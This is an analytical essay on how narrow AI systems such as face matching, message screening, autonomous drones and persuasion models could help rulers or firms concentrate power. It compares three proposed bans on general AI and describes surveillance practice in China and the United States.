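# Power Concentration Through Narrow AI: Surveillance, Weapons, Propaganda and Markets Without General AI

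## What keeps rulers dependent on other people

Power concentration occurs when a small group gains control over a state, an economy or a population and nobody else can check it any longer. Rulers have always needed other people for this, whether to fight, collect taxes, read intercepted letters or run power stations, and any of these people may refuse, bargain or change sides. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out in arguing that AI could weaken the tie between governments and the governed. Some proposals would address that danger by banning the most general kind of AI and leaving specialised systems legal. This would be enough only if specialised AI cannot free a ruler or a firm from the people who now limit its power.

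A narrow system is an AI system built for one kind of task, such as matching faces to passport photographs, and it cannot take on unrelated work. A narrow superhuman system does its one task better, faster or at far larger scale than skilled people, as chess programs have for many years. General AI, or AGI, matches or exceeds skilled people across most mental work and can act on its own. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of cognitive tasks. A system that could draft a decree, plan its enforcement and audit the budget, all at that standard, would qualify. Today's large language models are general-purpose models, which handle many kinds of task whether or not they count as general AI.

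Entrenchment means making existing power hard to take away by election, revolt, coup or outside pressure. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) describes how Hafez al-Asad, the president of Syria, used his last years to remove men who might have contested his son's succession.

### Seizing, holding and extending power

Taking power, keeping it and extending it over other countries each require help from different people, so a machine that is decisive for one may be of little use for another.

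In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the Forethought researcher describes two ways of seizing power. In a military coup, officers send units to occupy important buildings and declare themselves in charge. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their power one at a time, filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists, as happened in Venezuela.

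A military coup can succeed with few soldiers. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which Davidson draws on, argues that soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup will succeed. They capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they gather the commanders in a room, declare that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of the army can prevail even if most of the rest prefer the old ruler, because no unit knows what the others think. An executive coup needs a wider group of accomplices and a public justification that they can all support.

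Holding power takes even more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where soldiers had seized the state, but the country did not function without everyone else. The soldiers met widespread dissatisfaction with how they governed and eventually handed power to a more democratic government.

The precautions that keep a ruler safe at home often make it harder to extend power abroad. Quinlivan (1999) described how Iraq and Syria had politicised their armies to prevent coups and had accepted that those armies could not realise their full military potential as a result. A technology that made an army obedient without making it worse at fighting would remove that constraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which a country at the technological frontier turns a temporary lead into permanent dominance over other countries.

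### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory is the most systematic account of why supporters matter. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by two quantities. The selectorate, S, is the people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a modern democracy, S is the electorate. In a one-party state, S may be the party's members, and W a small group of powerful people among them. Two of the theory's founders explained in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022) that it also covers companies, where the shareholders have the vote.

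The number of supporters a leader needs, W, affects how she spends money. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors imagine a leader with $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can give them $100 each, which they will prefer to the public good. If she needs 100, she can give them only $10 each, and they would prefer the public good. On this account, decent government is a by-product of leaders needing many supporters.

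Loyalty depends on the ratio of W to S. A challenger can offer the leader's supporters a great deal today, but he cannot credibly promise to keep them afterwards. Once in office he will choose a coalition from the whole selectorate, and a defector's chance of belonging to it is W/S. (The 2002 paper calls this ratio the risk of exclusion, though it is really the chance of inclusion.)

In a hypothetical example, W is 10 and the treasury is $1,000 a year. The leader pays each supporter $20 a year, and supporters look ten years ahead. The challenger offers them the entire treasury in the first year, or $100 each. For the next nine years, he will pay $20 a year to each supporter he keeps.

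| Selectorate (S) | Chance that the challenger keeps a defector (W/S) | Value of staying | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $200 | $100 + $180 = $280 |
| 20 | 1/2 | $200 | $100 + $90 = $190 |
| 1,000 | 1/100 | $200 | $100 + $1.80 = $101.80 |

The supporters desert if the selectorate is 10, but narrowly stay if it is 20. If it is 1,000, the leader could cut their pay to $11 a year and they would still stay, leaving her $890 of every $1,000 to spend as she likes. The full model adds public goods, discounting of the future and personal affinities between leaders and followers, but the mechanism is the same. A leader can pay supporters less when many others could take their place. Supporters also have to believe the promise of future pay. The theorists noted in the Harvard Growth Lab talk that a leader whom people think is dying cannot make that promise believable, and often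 liberalises to stay in power.

If a narrow AI system does the work of some coalition members, W falls, and the leader has fewer people to pay and a stronger hold on those who remain. But the system also needs people to run it. Suppose ten engineers keep it running and only twelve people in the country know how. The leader could replace only two of them, so their bargaining position is close to that in the top row of the table. This extends the theory, which defines S by institutional say rather than technical skill, but I see no reason for the arithmetic to differ.

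*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical assessment of selectorate theory, calls it "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. S (the people with a say in choosing the ruler) and W (the number whose support the ruler needs) mean little where no formal rule governs the succession. The paper also finds the measurements of both flawed, which casts doubt on the theory's statistical claims about how long rulers survive. These problems weaken the cross-country findings more than the bargaining logic. They also mean that W can't simply be looked up for a real dictatorship.

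### How dictators lose office

Svolik distinguishes two threats to a dictator. The problem of authoritarian control is the threat from the masses, whom the regime excludes from power. The problem of authoritarian power-sharing is the threat from the dictator's allies, whom he needs because hardly any dictator has enough resources to rule alone. No independent authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and violence is always an option for settling a quarrel.

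Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day and lost it by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik calls every insider removal a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out, so his coups include Brezhnev's replacement of Khrushchev in 1964.

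On these figures, a system that watches crowds addresses the source of about a fifth of rulers' falls, while one that watches or replaces the ruler's own colleagues addresses the source of two-thirds. But the figures count only threats that succeeded, so they omit any uprisings that secret police prevented. The categories also overlap. Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania fell to a mass revolt in 1989, but only after the army had refused to go on using force against the protesters.

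A dictator who wins several contests with his allies may gather so much power that they can no longer credibly threaten him. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat. These rulers usually lose power for reasons other than a revolt by their allies. Stalin had a stroke, a foreign occupier removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi. Svolik thinks few dictators become this powerful, since allies who see it coming have strong reason to rebel. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a deal to share the spoils lasts only if the allies can make the ruler worse off for breaking it. Often they can do this simply because he needs their work, so a general whose work a machine can do has less leverage.

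### The guardianship dilemma

An armed force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In Madagascar, for example, an army unit named CAPSAT mutinied in 2009 during the uprising that brought Andry Rajoelina to power, according to DW. The same unit removed him in October 2025, amid protests over corruption and poor public services, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

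The dilemma is less absolute than it sounds. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, model a general who must choose between loyalty and a coup while an outside threat approaches, meaning any danger from beyond the government, foreign or domestic. If he takes over, he has to face that threat himself. His chance of beating an opponent is

θm₁ / (θm₁ + m₂),

where θ is his competence, m₁ his military resources and m₂ the opponent's.

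For example, if competence is 1, the general has 3 units of resources and the ruler's own defences have 1, a coup succeeds three times in four. Supreme power is worth 1 to the general and his present position 0.5, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by 0.1. Against a weak threat, which he would beat nine times in ten, loyalty is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and a coup 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.575, so he rebels. Against a grave threat, which he would beat one time in four, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup about 0.09, so he stays loyal. Even if the coup succeeded, he would probably lose the throne to the threat.

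A ruler who knows how grave the threat is can give the army enough to fight with and still keep it loyal. According to McMahon and Slantchev, the dilemma arises when the army knows more about the threat than the ruler does. She risks giving it too little, in which case it stays loyal but loses, or so much that it may turn on her. Narrow AI could therefore affect her dependence on the army even without replacing soldiers. An intelligence system that reports directly to her would narrow the gap in knowledge and so weaken the dilemma, while the same system in the hands of the general staff could widen the gap.

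Soldiers can also betray a ruler by standing aside. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little motive to save the current regime from an uprising. It fights for the ruler only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite, officers included. Paine expects rulers to choose competent officers only in narrow circumstances, while McMahon and Slantchev hold that a ruler does better to hire able officers and give them fewer resources. Either way, the ruler has to worry about what the officers want.

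One old remedy is to set one armed group against another. In August 2026, young soldiers in Niger mutinied against the ruling junta, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026). The presidential guard retook a key air base from them with the help of Russian forces, according to allAfrica's *'We're Back in Control'* (2026). The junta survived, but it now had to stay on good terms with both the guard and the Russian forces.

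### The replacement test

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a leader could replace soldiers, officials and workers all at once with AI systems loyal to one person. The paper assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Narrow systems would replace people one job at a time, so the question for each kind of system is which helpers it replaces and which it still needs.

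An AI system may abolish a job, or it may let one person do the work of a hundred, and that person can still refuse. Someone also has to build the system, supply it, repair it and act on its output. A ruler's dependence on these people varies with their number, with how many others could replace them, as the selectorate arithmetic suggests, and with how soon the system would stop working if they walked out. The people a system displaces matter too. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because it will leave them with more redundant and disaffected citizens. That argument concerns autonomous AI and productivity gains across the economy, so it applies less to a system that replaces a few thousand censors.

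A firm depends on its staff, suppliers, lenders and the shareholders who can vote out the board. If it replaces its staff with software, it still depends on its lenders. Similarly, a police state can use face-matching cameras at a railway station to replace the officers who used to watch passengers there, but it still needs technicians to keep the cameras running and a patrol willing to make the arrest.

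## What a ban on general AI would still allow

A ban on generality is any rule that forbids general AI and permits narrow systems. Even the strictest version would let a police state keep its face-matching cameras. Whether the state could also keep software that reads private messages depends on how the rule defines general AI. The definition could be based on the range of tasks a system performs, how it combines certain traits, or how much computation was used to train it.

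### Three places to draw the line

The strictest ban would permit only systems that work in a single domain. Such a law could use a test from Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and forbid any system that can take on a new task without retraining. That would outlaw today's language models but leave chess programs and image recognisers legal. Aguirre does not ask for a ban this broad, but considering one shows what a ruler would keep if every general-purpose model disappeared.

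Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, would forbid much less. He classifies AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if its scope is wide and it handles tasks that nobody trained it for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is intelligent, but neither is general. Aguirre considers GPT-4 general but neither autonomous nor intelligent in this sense.

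The rules get heavier with each trait. A developer may train a system that is strong in one trait without telling anyone, though the authorities may ask for a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before anyone uses it. A system strong in two traits needs registration, a safety case and independent audits. If a system is strong in all three, which is how Aguirre defines AGI, the developer needs approval before training starts and must show that people can control the result and shut it down. The developer would also be liable for harm without proof of fault. Aguirre expects these terms to deter companies altogether, so his ban on AGI is in practice a licence that nobody can yet earn. He prohibits outright only models that use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. (FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual sums a computer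 does.)

His examples date from March 2025. The best models of late 2026 work as agents on long tasks and match experts in many fields, so they would probably count as strong in all three traits. Applying his rules now would restrict systems already in wide use.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would have preferred to limit models' abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so the treaty limits computation instead. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must open its code and data to inspection and obtain written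 approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. Below 10²², anyone may train a model without approval. Existing models may keep running, but may not receive more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

To enforce these limits, governments would track AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could not practically train a forbidden model. The treaty would also restrict the design of better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose systems more capable or cheaper to train. It would permit and encourage research on specific applications, including task-specific robotics.

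The draft contains no rule against surveillance or autonomous weapons as such. Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to object to monitoring of their data centres, so they allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. The inspectors would still have to verify that nobody was training a forbidden model there, but a database of dissidents would be outside their remit.

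### Four systems under each ban

| System | Single-task ban | Aguirre's rules | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-matching network | Legal | Legal, perhaps with a safety case | Legal without a report |
| Model that reads and summarises intercepted messages | Illegal | Legal with conditions, unless it amounts to AGI | Legal if it uses an existing or small enough model |
| Drone that picks its own target | Legal | Legal, with registration and audits if it matches experts | Legal |
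| Language model tuned for persuasion | Illegal | Legal with conditions, unless it amounts to AGI | Legal if the tuning stays within the limits |

The face-matching network does one job and takes no action of its own, so its only strong trait is expert-level accuracy. Its training also falls far below the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires reporting. If a network needs 10¹¹ operations to learn from one photograph, and its developers show it ten million photographs twenty times each, training takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is 1/500 of the reporting threshold, and 16 H100s could finish in about twenty minutes. The draft's commentary gives image recognition as an example of an "obviously-safe" technology that the treaty's definition of AI should exclude. That makes sense if the danger is superintelligence, but surveillance cameras can also use image recognition to find dissidents in a crowd.

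The message reader is harder to classify. A model that can summarise conversations on any subject is general-purpose, so the single-task ban forbids it. An intelligence agency could still train separate networks to transcribe speech, translate it and flag chosen topics, but analysts would have to read the flagged messages themselves. Under Aguirre's rules, the model is general and needs registration and audits if it summarises as well as an expert. National authorities approve the audits, so a government would be examining its own intelligence agency. If someone could easily turn the model into an expert-level agent, it would count as AGI. The agency could avoid this by choosing an older or weaker model, which might be good enough for summaries. Under MIRI's draft, the agency could keep using a model from before the treaty.

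A drone that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action is an autonomous weapon. It is also a narrow system if it can only fly and attack. Aguirre's scheme treats it much like a self-driving car, which he would leave under existing regulation. But if it flies and aims as well as a skilled pilot, it is strong in two traits and needs audits, again from the government that owns it. He notes that the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, exempts military AI altogether. MIRI's limits on training would hardly affect the drone, but its limits on hardware might. The draft counts chips in one place as a single cluster. Read literally, it would require monitoring of a depot with more than 1,600 drones if each carried a chip with a hundredth of an H100's computing power. Nothing in the commentary suggests that MIRI intended this.

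The single-task ban would have its largest effect on the persuasion model. It would forbid the model and leave only narrower tools, such as programs that choose which advertisement to show. MIRI's draft would barely restrict the model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word fragment the model reads. The 10²² FLOP that need no approval are therefore enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion fragments, more text than all of English Wikipedia. A propaganda ministry could take a downloadable model and tune it extensively without telling anyone.

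Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit in mid-2025, and judged that nobody could recall the ones already released. A treaty signed at the end of 2026 would leave much stronger models in use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if developers train a dangerous model before the treaty takes effect, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive.

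### Narrow parts joined together

All three bans are hard to apply to composite systems, which combine many narrow parts. A security service could use ordinary software to connect a face matcher, a phone-location tracker, a program that ranks people by suspicion and another that plans patrols. Each would pass its output to the next, and together they would do much of a surveillance bureau's work.

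In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep The Future Human* on what to build instead of AGI, Aguirre proposes combining AI with conventional software in ways that people can monitor and understand. No part of such a system would come close to AGI, but the whole could be highly general and capable. The chapter credits earlier work, including Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which many specialised services together do general work without any single general agent. If Drexler is right, a ban on general systems would still allow general capability.

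A single-task law would have to specify whether it applies to a system's parts or to the whole. The first would allow the surveillance bureau, but the second might also prohibit a hospital from linking its X-ray reader to its appointment system. Aguirre's accounting adds up the training computation of every network that contributes to an output, but a thousand networks of 10²⁰ FLOP each total only 10²³, a ten-thousandth of his limit. The count also stops wherever a person has significantly changed what passes from one part to the next. MIRI's draft treaty applies its thresholds to each training run, so a government could train a thousand separate networks just below the reporting level without having to report any of them to the inspectors, even though together they would use nearly ten times the computation that the treaty prohibits in a single run.

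Aguirre relies on human control to keep such systems safe. People must make the important decisions, and whatever the system does alone must stay within guaranteed limits. These requirements guard against software escaping its operators' control, but they don't prevent the operators from misusing it. A secret police chief who approves every arrest proposed by a composite system would meet the requirement for human control.

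According to the chapter, a composite of narrow systems may take more engineering effort than one large network. Someone has to connect the parts, repair the connections when a camera supplier changes its software, and build another part when opponents change their methods. A general system could do some of that work itself. A ruler who uses a composite depends on engineers who know how the parts fit together, and if few people know this, selectorate theory implies that those engineers have a strong bargaining position.

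### What the proponents say about concentrated power

Proponents of a ban do not claim that it would solve the problem of concentrated power. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists mass surveillance, manipulation and an arms race in AI weapons among the harms of AGI, but acknowledges that existing systems already cause many of them. Scher and colleagues describe surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression as routes to extreme concentrations of power. They put these among the catastrophes that "humanity can probably survive", while their treaty is meant to prevent the one they think humanity would not survive. They want governments to use the halt to work on power concentration and other problems, such as mass unemployment.

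Aguirre regards the ban as the first step against concentrated power, because AGI could directly replace people and whole groups of people. He then asks what else would be necessary. He doubts that releasing models for anyone to use would be enough, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives, and since users can strip the safeguards from a released model. He proposes three main remedies:

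- **Public AI development.** Governments under democratic oversight, or nonprofits like Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, would build AI with a charter to serve the public.
- **Payment for data.** AI companies would pay the people whose writing and other data their models learn from. Governments could also buy shares in the companies and pay dividends to citizens.
- **Loyal assistants.** Everyone would have access to an AI assistant with a legal duty to put its user's interests ahead of its provider's, as a lawyer must for a client.

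These remedies suit a democracy worried about large firms. A loyal assistant could warn its user about a manipulative advertisement, and payment for data would spread some of the profits. Aguirre also wants laws against AI that impersonates people, and ways to trace where a picture or text came from, which would make propaganda harder to disguise. But these measures all depend on a government that answers to its citizens. An autocrat could use publicly owned AI as an instrument of rule and withhold dividends from protesters. Even a loyal assistant would not keep its user's face out of a police database. On whether societies can manage the tools that remain after a ban, *Engineering the future* answers "a clear...maybe", and it adds that the failure to control social media so far is a bad sign.

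### The power to enforce the ban

Any of these bans needs an authority that can find out what large computers are doing and stop them. In Aguirre's plan, a "governor", by default the company that sells the AI chips, would control security features built into them. The governor could locate a chip by timing its replies to signed messages, since no reply can travel faster than light. It could also limit which chips connect to each other and license computation in small amounts, so that a model stops working when the next licence fails to arrive. A ruler who controlled the governor could switch off an opposition newspaper's AI or a rival firm's data centre.

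Aguirre concedes that within a country this scheme looks much like nationalising computation, but says that it would cover only a few large companies and clusters, that the governor would see how much computing takes place but not the data or the models, and that outsiders could inspect the governor's software. He also thinks it far safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies. The best protection he offers is to divide the job among several governors. If a model needs licences from any three of five, a ruler has to control three of them to switch it off. That helps only if the governors are really independent, which is unlikely if they are all based in one autocrat's capital.

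MIRI's later draft treaty gives control to fewer countries than its earlier one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave every member state a vote in a general conference and set up a council of 15 states. The later draft gives control to a council that initially has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The earlier inspectorate would have kept information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, while the later one would pass everything it learns to both countries. Scher and colleagues defend the change as realistic, arguing that no agreement could work without both countries and that a small council can act quickly. Under the later draft, a third country that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need both to agree, unless the model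 fell under an exemption.

The draft also provides for surveillance of people. Inspectors could interview AI researchers and track where they work, and governments would punish banned research, including teaching or publishing it. The top companies employ about 5,000 such researchers by MIRI's estimate, so this would cover far fewer people than surveillance of a whole population. How far surveillance spreads depends on whether the research ban works. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to inspect ordinary computers or give up enforcing the limit. The drafters say such inspection might be impossible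 and would certainly be undesirable, which is one reason they would restrict research.

They respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they say, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear plants, controls exports and conducts extensive surveillance, and that multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse. This answer is reasonable if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. But it offers little reassurance to people whose government already has the narrow tools and would now gain powers over computing as well.

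Two of the drafters had earlier been less confident. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared a global halt with other policies. They rated the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war as low under a halt, but the risk of bad lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium. They also rated lock-in risk as medium under today's light regulation, and as high only if the US government raced to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. These ratings are judgements, but even the halt's supporters saw no clear gain over today's regulation in preventing lock-in.

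A ban can also take useful tools away from citizens. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay that does not represent the views of OpenAI or Harvard, argues that restricting AI to trusted parties reduces some risks but increases the risk of concentrated power. Officials cannot hide wrongdoing from an AI monitor by burying it in documents, and investigators could let the monitor read secret files and then erase its memory. The essay therefore argues that courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens should have strong models. It accepts narrow safety rules and does not discuss any of these three bans.

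The objection is strongest against the single-task ban. A journalist with a million leaked pages would lose the model that could read them, while the police would keep their face-matching network. Aguirre would let citizens keep any general model that falls short of AGI, and his loyal assistants are meant to give everyone access to such models. MIRI's draft would let a newspaper keep using existing models through a monitored data centre. A university would have less freedom to build its own because of the draft's 16-chip limit, which MIRI's *Summary* compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The limits on general models would also constrain the government, if it obeyed them, but it would still have the cameras, their records and the legal power to act on them.

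## Identifying and tracking people at scale

Police have to complete five steps before cameras and intercepted messages can help a ruler. They collect images, locations and messages; match a face or number plate to a record; link that record to everything else they know about the person; choose which results an analyst should look at; and send officers. Narrow systems match faces and plates well, and ordinary databases do most of the linking. Language models matter most in choosing what analysts see, because police forces used to have too few people for that step.

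### From a camera to an arrest

Pudong, a district of Shanghai, gathers much of its data in an operations centre that officials call the City Brain. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites 2021 press reports that the centre had access to at least 290,000 cameras. The centre also tracks emergency calls, visitor numbers in parks and breaches of waste rules. People still collect some of the information. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes China's grid workers, who are usually paid to watch an assigned neighbourhood and report incidents through an app. Huawei has filed a patent for a network that pinpoints where a grid worker took a photograph.

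A face-matching network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. To identify a passer-by, the system compares her list with those in a database and reports a match if the difference is small enough. With a looser threshold, police catch more wanted people but also stop more innocent ones. Number plates are easier, since the software only has to read a few characters and look them up. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a face-recognition system, ordered by a police department in Heilongjiang province in 2018, that had to cover at least 30 million people. Other narrow systems recognise events. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* reports that the Chinese camera maker Dahua has offered an alarm for unfurled banners, which seems useful only against protests.

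Linking records needs little or no AI. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) explains how China's Golden Shield Project linked them with the technology of the early 2000s. Each local police platform holds residents' photographs, identity numbers, addresses and household members, along with a list of people to watch. Hotels, internet cafés, railway stations and ticket offices scan identity cards. If a petitioner on the list (someone seeking redress from the authorities) books a train to Beijing, the system notifies her local police, who send officers to stop her. None of the three versions of a ban on general AI would affect this system.

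When records are linked, a person who evades one sensor can also be identified through others. During China's 2022 "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns, the police had cameras, phone trackers and biometric databases. According to Ryan and colleagues, they traced and visited even protesters who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer. But ChinaFile, which analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020, judged that the country's millions of surveillance devices were only partly coordinated at best and that it was unclear how well they worked.

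Choosing what analysts see was long the weakest step in mass surveillance. When Edward Snowden revealed the mass collection of data by America's National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, the agency was collecting far more than it could analyse in real time, and it struggled to show Congress any results. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, writes that its best example was a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

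Chinese police are now using language models to search surveillance footage. Cities are adding the models to old camera networks, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. An officer can type "woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching clips, and a manager at the camera maker Hikvision said that police no longer need to review footage by hand. Police in Datong have sought a narrower system, with cameras that label people by gender, posture and clothing. Officers could search those labels without a language model, but only for traits the cameras label.

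Language models can also combine different kinds of records. In February 2025, Hangzhou announced that its City Brain had adopted DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu, said their own DeepSeek platform analyses suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. However, Ryan and colleagues consider such uses fairly early. Many of the more ambitious designs exist as patents or proposals, including one from the Fujian Police Academy that would detect a protest as it forms, and China Media Project leaves open whether all of them will enter service.

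Sending officers can be fast once the other steps work. In 2020, the newspaper of China's police ministry described how Hangzhou's system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. This is a single success, reported by the police themselves. Arrests still require officers, but the state may not need them for minor offences. A town in Pudong ordered software that would "automatically discover and intelligently enforce the law" against offences such as illegal parking, possibly by issuing electronic fines.

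### Purchased data and legal limits

American agencies can often buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. But phone apps gather similar records, and data brokers sell them. Agencies have argued that buying data is not a search and so requires no warrant. Ball describes how purchased data can also identify the people behind anonymous accounts. Someone who once used an X account to log in to a delivery service may have linked that account to their real name and perhaps their home address.

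Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police, is combining many kinds of records. By October 2026 it had deployed 12 AI applications and was building a common data layer across its enforcement systems, according to *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026). *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the agency had also analysed voter data in bulk and planned to move the results into ELITE, an app that the data company Palantir built to help ICE target immigrants. Court records from a lawsuit over an observer of ICE show that the agency's data on a person can feed into border screening, according to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026).

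The law required a privacy assessment of ELITE, but the government never published one. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, also found that recruits could see restricted information before passing background checks. An officer with such access can look up a stranger without asking the official who collected the record, who might once have refused.

The main American law on surveillance of private messages is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners end up in the same databases. According to Techdirt's *section 702* coverage, the FBI can then search for and read the American side of a conversation without a warrant, and the Americans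 involved have little chance of finding out.

FISA Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a special court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law allows collection until the certification expires. The government wants Congress to restore the authority, while civil-liberties groups want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in November some Democrats were preparing to help extend the programme through the annual defence bill, although their party's incoming majority would probably reform it.

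A warrant rule would clearly apply when an agent searches a database for an American's name, but Congress might have to define "search" to include a model that scans the whole database and returns a ranked list of conversations.

In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a minister and an independent judicial commissioner to approve warrants for bulk interception. How the intelligence agencies then use the data is largely secret. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, inferred their probable uses of AI from leaks, procurement notices and official statements. It concluded that AI can probably help them analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It also found that the government exempts the agencies from many of its rules on AI.

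The facial recognition rules that China introduced in March 2025 constrain private firms much more than the police. According to AI CERTs' *China's Surveillance State Expands Despite New Facial Rules*, shopping centres must delete face data within six months unless customers renew their consent, but legal scholars have criticised the rules for setting no limits on live police watchlists.

### The cost of reading everyone's messages

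AI has greatly reduced the cost and labour of mass surveillance, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues. A rough calculation for text messages suggests how large the reduction is.

Suppose a country has 50 million people, who each send 40 messages a day with an average of 15 words, or about 20 word fragments. Software groups the messages into conversations of 20 and passes each conversation to a small language model, along with 200 fragments of instructions. For each conversation, the model reads 600 fragments and writes a ten-fragment assessment. Assume the model costs $0.10 per million fragments read and $0.40 per million written, prices that small commercial models had reached by 2025. The human alternative is an analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, works 225 days a year and costs $30,000 a year.

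| | Language model | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Daily reading | 60 billion fragments | 30 billion words |
| Daily requirement | $6,400 | 250,000 analysts on duty |
| Total staff for reading | None | About 406,000 |
| Annual cost | $2.3 million | $12.2 billion |
| Annual cost per resident | 5 cents | $243 |

The model is about 5,000 times cheaper, and one that cost ten times as much would still be 500 times cheaper. Most of the remaining expense is checking what it flags. If it flags one conversation in 10,000 and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each, the agency needs about 340 analysts. Together they would cost $10 million a year, more than four times the cost of the model.

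A ban on general-purpose models would raise this cost, but many governments could still afford it. If the agency had to use a narrow topic classifier instead, and it flagged ten times as many conversations to catch the same people, checking them would take about 3,400 analysts and $100 million a year. Ten times as many people would also know about the programme and could leak it.

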